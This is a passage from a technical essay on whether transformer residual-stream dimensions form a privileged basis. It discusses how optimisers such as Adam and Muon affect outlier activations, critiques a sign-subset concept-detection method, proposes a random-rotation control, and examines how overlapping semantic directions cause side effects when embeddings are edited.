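1. Normalisation. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model without the subtraction and with one shared scale, and its tails were at least as heavy.
2. Rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.
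3. The basis of the computation. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer. The heavy tails appeared in the basis where the layers computed, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When every read and write had a different rotation, only small tails remained.

Both models with built-in rotations performed about as well as the original. The axes had become special during training, but good performance did not depend on this. This left Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, as the most likely cause, though the team did not claim to have proved its role.

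### How an optimiser can prefer certain axes

Adam divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, this changes every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever its gradient. Suppose gradient descent would move two weights in the direction (1, 0.1). Adam would move them in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient descent direction becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1). In the original axes, that second move is (1.41, 0), so Adam takes a different step on the same problem when the axes change.

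*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient always makes an optimiser depend on the axes. Adam and several related optimisers have this dependence, but gradient descent and two matrix-based optimisers, Muon and Shampoo, do not. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that, for a family of networks, the decision boundaries learned with Shampoo rotate with the data.

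Singh also trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. In each pair, the second model's query and key matrices were rotated copies of the first model's, so the two initially computed the same function. Under gradient descent, the models differed only by rounding noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Because the rotation was inside the attention heads, the experiment shows that Adam responds to axes that can't affect a model's output, but it doesn't show that features in the residual stream line up with single dimensions.

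Experiments with other optimisers support the idea that Adam contributes to the privileged basis in the residual stream. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up to the 2023 study, reports that a model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis when trained with gradient descent instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that nearly eliminates the outliers by rotating the gradients before estimating their sizes. *S2D* (2026) summarises work in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with gradient descent.

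Changing the optimiser doesn't always reduce excess kurtosis much. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis reached 1,819 with Adam. It was 1,575 when they used Muon for everything except the token embeddings, which still used Adam, and 361 when they used Muon for the embeddings too.

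The outliers disappeared, with an excess kurtosis of 0.04, only when the team combined Muon with both a single shared scale in the normalisation layers and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings that spreads their large values over many dimensions. This model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, so the outliers contributed little to performance.

This fits with the 2023 experiments, in which the shared scale didn't help while Adam was still in use. Adam and per-dimension scales may each be able to produce outliers, so removing only one could still leave outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) also reports only small differences in activation kurtosis between models optimised with Adam and with Muon. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one.

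A privileged basis in this sense doesn't imply that most dimensions have separate meanings. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian values and one is 20 times their typical size, the kurtosis is about 74, even though the Gaussian coordinates could be in an arbitrary basis.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that the values of single residual-stream dimensions change smoothly from layer to layer, even though the architecture gives those dimensions no special role. But each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so if those additions are small, the value along any fixed direction will change smoothly. The finding would be evidence that single dimensions are special only if values along random directions changed less smoothly.

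### From a concept to a set of signs

Nalagatla and colleagues make a more direct case for reading dimensions. They reduce each hidden state to its signs and build a detector for a concept such as "animal" from a list of example tokens, usually 50:

1. For each dimension, find the share of example tokens with a positive sign, p⁺, and the share of all other vocabulary tokens with a positive sign, p⁻.
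2. Give the dimension a score of (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|)/2. A dimension that is positive for 90% of animals and 20% of other tokens scores 0.85.
3. Keep every dimension with a score of at least 0.75, and record which sign the concept favours. The result is a signed subset of the dimensions.
4. Score a new token by the fraction of the subset's dimensions that have the expected sign.

They measure the final detector by its AUC, the probability that a token belonging to the concept scores higher than one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers up to 175 concepts per model. Its chance level is the 95th percentile of the best single-dimension score for random sets of 50 tokens.

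| Model | Best single dimension | Chance level | Whole subset (AUC) | Concepts found without labels | Concepts per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.874 | 0.646 | 0.9997 | 682,323 | 267 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.9989 | 422,645 | 165 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.9983 | 81,006 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.9992 | 286,123 | 56 |

Single dimensions detect concepts well above chance, but the subset does much better. On a harder test of telling apart related concepts, such as animals and foods, the average AUC was 0.977. The detectors also work in running text, with average AUCs between 0.82 and 0.96, although only about 58% of the dimensions keep the sign they had for isolated tokens.

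A dimension whose sign is positive for half the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, even if all the example tokens have the same sign. A score of 0.877 requires that at most a quarter of the other tokens have the sign associated with the concept. The highest-scoring dimensions therefore have the same sign for most of the vocabulary.

To find concepts without labels, the researchers collect the 60 tokens with the most similar signs to each token. They then split each group using the dimensions on which its members' signs differ. For instance, the neighbours of "France" separate into capitals and other countries. A group counts as a concept if its shared signs allow a shorter description of its members than chance would. The procedure produces eight catalogues of 37,000 to 682,000 concepts each when applied to the hidden states and the embedding matrices.

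These totals depend on when two groups count as the same concept. Nalagatla and colleagues merge two groups if they share at least 90% of their combined distinct tokens. Two groups of 18 tokens that share 17 remain separate, because 17/19 is just under 90%. They report an average overlap of 0.000 between concepts, but near-copies would barely change an average over all pairs. If every concept in the largest catalogue had 100 near-copies with an overlap of 0.85, the average would still be only about 0.0001. They don't claim that their totals are the true number of concepts.

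### Probes, sign flips and untrained models

Nalagatla and colleagues claim that dimensions are functionally independent, meaning that combining them nonlinearly brings no gain. To test this, they trained two probes for each concept in Qwen 3.5-4B. One was logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the dimensions. The other was a neural network with 128 hidden units, which can also combine them nonlinearly. With 4,000 training examples, the average AUC was 0.9992 for logistic regression and 0.9987 for the neural network.

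This is good evidence that these concepts are linearly readable, though a baseline of 0.9992 leaves almost no room for improvement. It isn't evidence about whether they line up with single dimensions, because logistic regression can use any direction in the space. If we rotate the hidden states, rotating its weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. The comparison between linear and nonlinear readouts would therefore give about the same result in a random basis.

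They also found that the signs of the probe's weights agreed with the favoured signs of the concept's dimensions in 91% to 98% of cases. They described the weights as axis-aligned, but the weights for each concept cover 306 to 493 dimensions, so they don't tie the concept to a single dimension. Similar sign agreement is likely in any basis with weakly correlated coordinates, because a linear probe then tends to weight each coordinate according to how far the concept shifts it.

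Intervention experiments also suggest that features span groups of dimensions. As a model processed text, the researchers flipped the signs of a concept's dimensions away from the expected pattern and measured the effect on the scores (logits) of related output words. In Gemma 3-4B, flipping the signs for "countries" lowered these scores by 24.5 on average, while flipping an equal number of random dimensions lowered them by 4.3. Effects in the other models were smaller, and flipping had little effect on one concept in Mistral 7B and one in Qwen3-32B. The effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 flips (8% to 20% of the dimensions in a model with 2,560). In Qwen3-32B, it appeared at layer 60 of 64 but not at layer 48, although the concepts were readable there.

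Forcing the same dimensions *towards* the expected signs did not make a concept appear. The researchers instead calculated a target pattern from the model's output matrix and pushed 150 to 300 coordinates inside the attention layers towards it, which produced fluent text about the concept in 60% to 77% of trials. They conclude that reading and writing use different dimensions, because a dimension's strength for reading had a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11 with the sign of its target. But strength, as they define it for the image models, has no sign, so its correlation with a positive or negative target could be near zero even if reading and writing used the same dimensions.

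When the networks were untrained, with random weights, the method found none of the 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in Mistral 7B. Training must therefore create the patterns, but this result would also appear in any basis if training created concept directions without regard to the axes.

### Signed subsets as directions

Write s_d for the sign of dimension d in a token's hidden state and π_d for the sign that a concept expects there, with π_d equal to zero outside the concept's subset. If the subset has k dimensions, the fraction of matching signs is

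½ + (1/2k) Σ π_d s_d.

Apart from the constants, this is the dot product of the token's sign vector with π. Each signed subset is therefore a direction in the space, and counting matches projects only the signs of the hidden state onto that direction. In Qwen 3.5-4B's catalogue, the median subset has 137 dimensions. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.085 with each of those axes, compared with 1 for a feature aligned with a single axis.

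The catalogue contains 267 such directions per dimension, so the directions must share dimensions. If 137 dimensions per concept is typical, the average dimension belongs to about 36,500 concepts. Two random subsets of 137 dimensions share about seven, and their directions have a typical overlap of 0.02, the same as two random directions in the space. If we count each entry as a feature, this is superposition by the usual definition.

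The number of detectable concepts doesn't prove that the model is in superposition, though, because many concepts could be combinations of a smaller number of features. If a layer had separate perpendicular directions for "animal", "French" and "plural", a suitable sum of them would detect French plural words for animals without any additional feature. The layer would then have more detectable concepts than values a decoder could recover independently.

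Nalagatla and colleagues argue that sign patterns give the network another way to represent many features. With D dimensions there are 3ᴰ − 1 possible signed subsets, because each dimension can be positive, negative or absent, and at least one must be present. They conclude that features don't need to compete for perpendicular directions. The formula counts possible patterns, but a network also has to represent several of them at once.

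Suppose that eleven concepts are active, each is randomly assigned a sign on each of 137 dimensions, and each dimension takes the majority sign. Each active concept's signs then match on about 62% of the dimensions, while an inactive concept's match on 50%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 51 active concepts, the match for each falls to 56%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If each concept uses only 5% of the dimensions, concepts collide less often, and it would take about 190 other active concepts to put ten competing signs on each dimension. As with overlapping directions, the limit still depends on how many features are active together.

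Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) reach a compatible view from networks' weights in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They studied small networks that compute logical functions and used the signs of the weights to identify each feature's code, which is the set of neurons the feature uses. Different codes share neurons, so the shared neurons respond to several features and the features interfere. They present these codes as a way to reframe superposition.

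Comparisons with sparse autoencoders also suggest that the useful unit is a subset of dimensions. On held-out example tokens in Gemma 3-4B, the sign subsets had an average AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.971 for the autoencoder's best single feature. To classify whole documents, the researchers built a dictionary of 16,000 sign patterns from the output matrix. The best single pattern classified 83.7% of documents correctly, compared with 89.1% for the best autoencoder feature, but the two dictionaries performed equally well when a classifier could use 50 features. This is impressive for a method that needs no training, though the dictionary has six times as many entries as the model has dimensions.

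### Signs in a random basis

Two hidden states that point in similar directions will have similar signs in almost any basis. The geometry is the same as for the signs of two correlated Gaussian dimensions. If the angle between the states is θ, the expected share of matching signs along random axes is

1 − θ/π.

Two hidden-state vectors at 90 degrees to each other should have matching signs on about half the axes of a random basis. The expected share rises to two thirds at 60 degrees and five sixths at 30 degrees. With 2,560 axes, the measured share is usually within two percentage points of the expected share. Searching for tokens with similar signs in a random basis is thus nearly the same as searching for tokens at small angles. If "Paris" and "Rome" point in similar directions, the search will find them together, whatever the axes mean.

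A single dimension may score well even if the model's axes are not special. If two tokens of the same concept have an average cosine of 0.4 after we subtract the vocabulary average, the best of 2,560 random directions would score about 0.87, which is close to the published scores. This estimate treats the values along each direction as Gaussian and assumes that the vocabulary average is about as long as a typical token's deviation from it. The real cosines may be lower, in which case the model's own axes would do better than random ones.

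Nalagatla and colleagues do not report a random-rotation control in the paper or its appendices. Their other controls use random sets of tokens, untrained models, shuffled signs and unrelated subsets. Each of these destroys or replaces the concept's direction, so the method would fail under these controls in a rotated basis too. For example, shuffling the signs of the final hidden state reduces next-token accuracy to zero, but only because the signs no longer match the weights applied to them.

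Some of their results already compare different sets of axes. Attention layers compute "value" vectors from the hidden state through a learned matrix, and we could rotate these vectors without changing the model's output by undoing the rotation in the next matrix. The average best score was 0.883 in Gemma's value vectors and 0.877 in its residual stream, compared with 0.842 and 0.854 for Mistral, and 0.864 and 0.871 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers conclude that the value projection preserves an axis-aligned structure. Another explanation is that the test gives similar results in most bases, though Adam might also have privileged the axes of the value vectors.

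Neurons have only a slight advantage over residual-stream dimensions, even though the architecture privileges neurons' axes. In a separate comparison, the best single neurons scored between 0.787 and 0.861, and the best single residual-stream dimensions scored between 0.773 and 0.844. Neurons scored higher in three of the four models, but there were 3.5 to 5 times as many of them to choose from.

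A random rotation might improve results in the researchers' test, which predicts the next token from signs alone. The cosine between a vector and its list of signs equals the average magnitude of its values divided by their root mean square. This is 0.80 for Gaussian values but 0.71 in the example with one coordinate 20 times the usual size. Rotation spreads the outlier over all coordinates, so the signs keep more of the vector's direction.

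Keeping only the sign is an extreme form of rounding, and *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses rotation to reduce the damage from a milder form, rounding to four bits. The rotation removes outliers from a language model's hidden states without itself changing the model's output.

The missing control would take little compute. For Qwen 3.5-4B, it means multiplying the stored states of about 248,000 tokens by a random rotation matrix (about 1.6 trillion multiplications) and then repeating the scoring. Using several rotations would show how much the results vary. If the best scores fell from 0.87 towards the chance level of about 0.65, the original axes would clearly matter. If they stayed near 0.87, the experiment would be measuring how tokens of a concept cluster in the space. Researchers could also test the sign flips by rotating the state, flipping signs and rotating back.

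Another test would use the checkpoints that Park and colleagues released. If single dimensions are readable because Adam favours the axes, they should be less readable in a model trained mostly with Muon and without outliers.

Nalagatla and colleagues answer the objection that their method is compatible with superposition by arguing that how a network encodes features is a separate question from how a researcher can decode them. Matching signs one dimension at a time can be enough to decode features even when their directions overlap. Their toy networks support this, since sign counting worked there despite known superposition.

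The reply defends functional independence, but if the decoder works whether or not features line up with dimensions, its success is not evidence either way about whether they do. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the open problem has shifted from finding the right rotation to cataloguing what each dimension encodes. Their results better support cataloguing signed subsets of dimensions, since detection is far more accurate with whole subsets than with single dimensions, and flipping signs has an effect only when it involves hundreds of dimensions.

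### Overlap that carries meaning

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that some overlap between features reflects relationships between concepts, whereas people who argue for giving each feature its own dimension treat overlap as a drawback. Kozlowski and colleagues defined 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words in the embeddings of Gemma 3 models. They then projected 301 words onto these scales and compared the results with ratings by 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

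The scales overlapped much as the human ratings do. Three combined dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, whereas three out of 28 unrelated scales of equal variance would account for 11%. The three dimensions resembled factors psychologists have long found in such ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

Kozlowski and colleagues edited a word's embedding by moving it along one scale, then asked the model where the word fell on the others. Making "winter" more beautiful also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. Across the scales, these side effects were proportional to the cosine between the edited scale's direction and the affected scale's direction. Researchers can therefore use the cosine to predict many side effects before making an edit.

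Changing one feature without changing another is harder when their directions overlap. Suppose two unit-length directions, for softness and kindness, have a cosine of 0.4. An edit of size 1 along the softness direction raises the kindness reading by 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the kindness direction from the edit cancels that change, but the softness reading then rises by only 0.84. The edit also makes the word softer without making it kinder, a combination that may be unusual in the model's training data.

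Rotating the space doesn't change this overlap, but whitening can reduce it by stretching the space until the embeddings vary equally in every direction. But when Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, so some of the information about what the words mean was in the overlap.

Signed subsets have the same problem with side effects. In experiments by Nalagatla and colleagues, the subsets for different concepts shared about 35% of their dimensions, and flipping the signs for one concept also lowered the output scores for others. Flipping only the unshared dimensions affected the other concept no more than random flips did. The researchers don't report how well this smaller set suppressed its own concept, which matters because flips have little effect until they cover several hundred dimensions.
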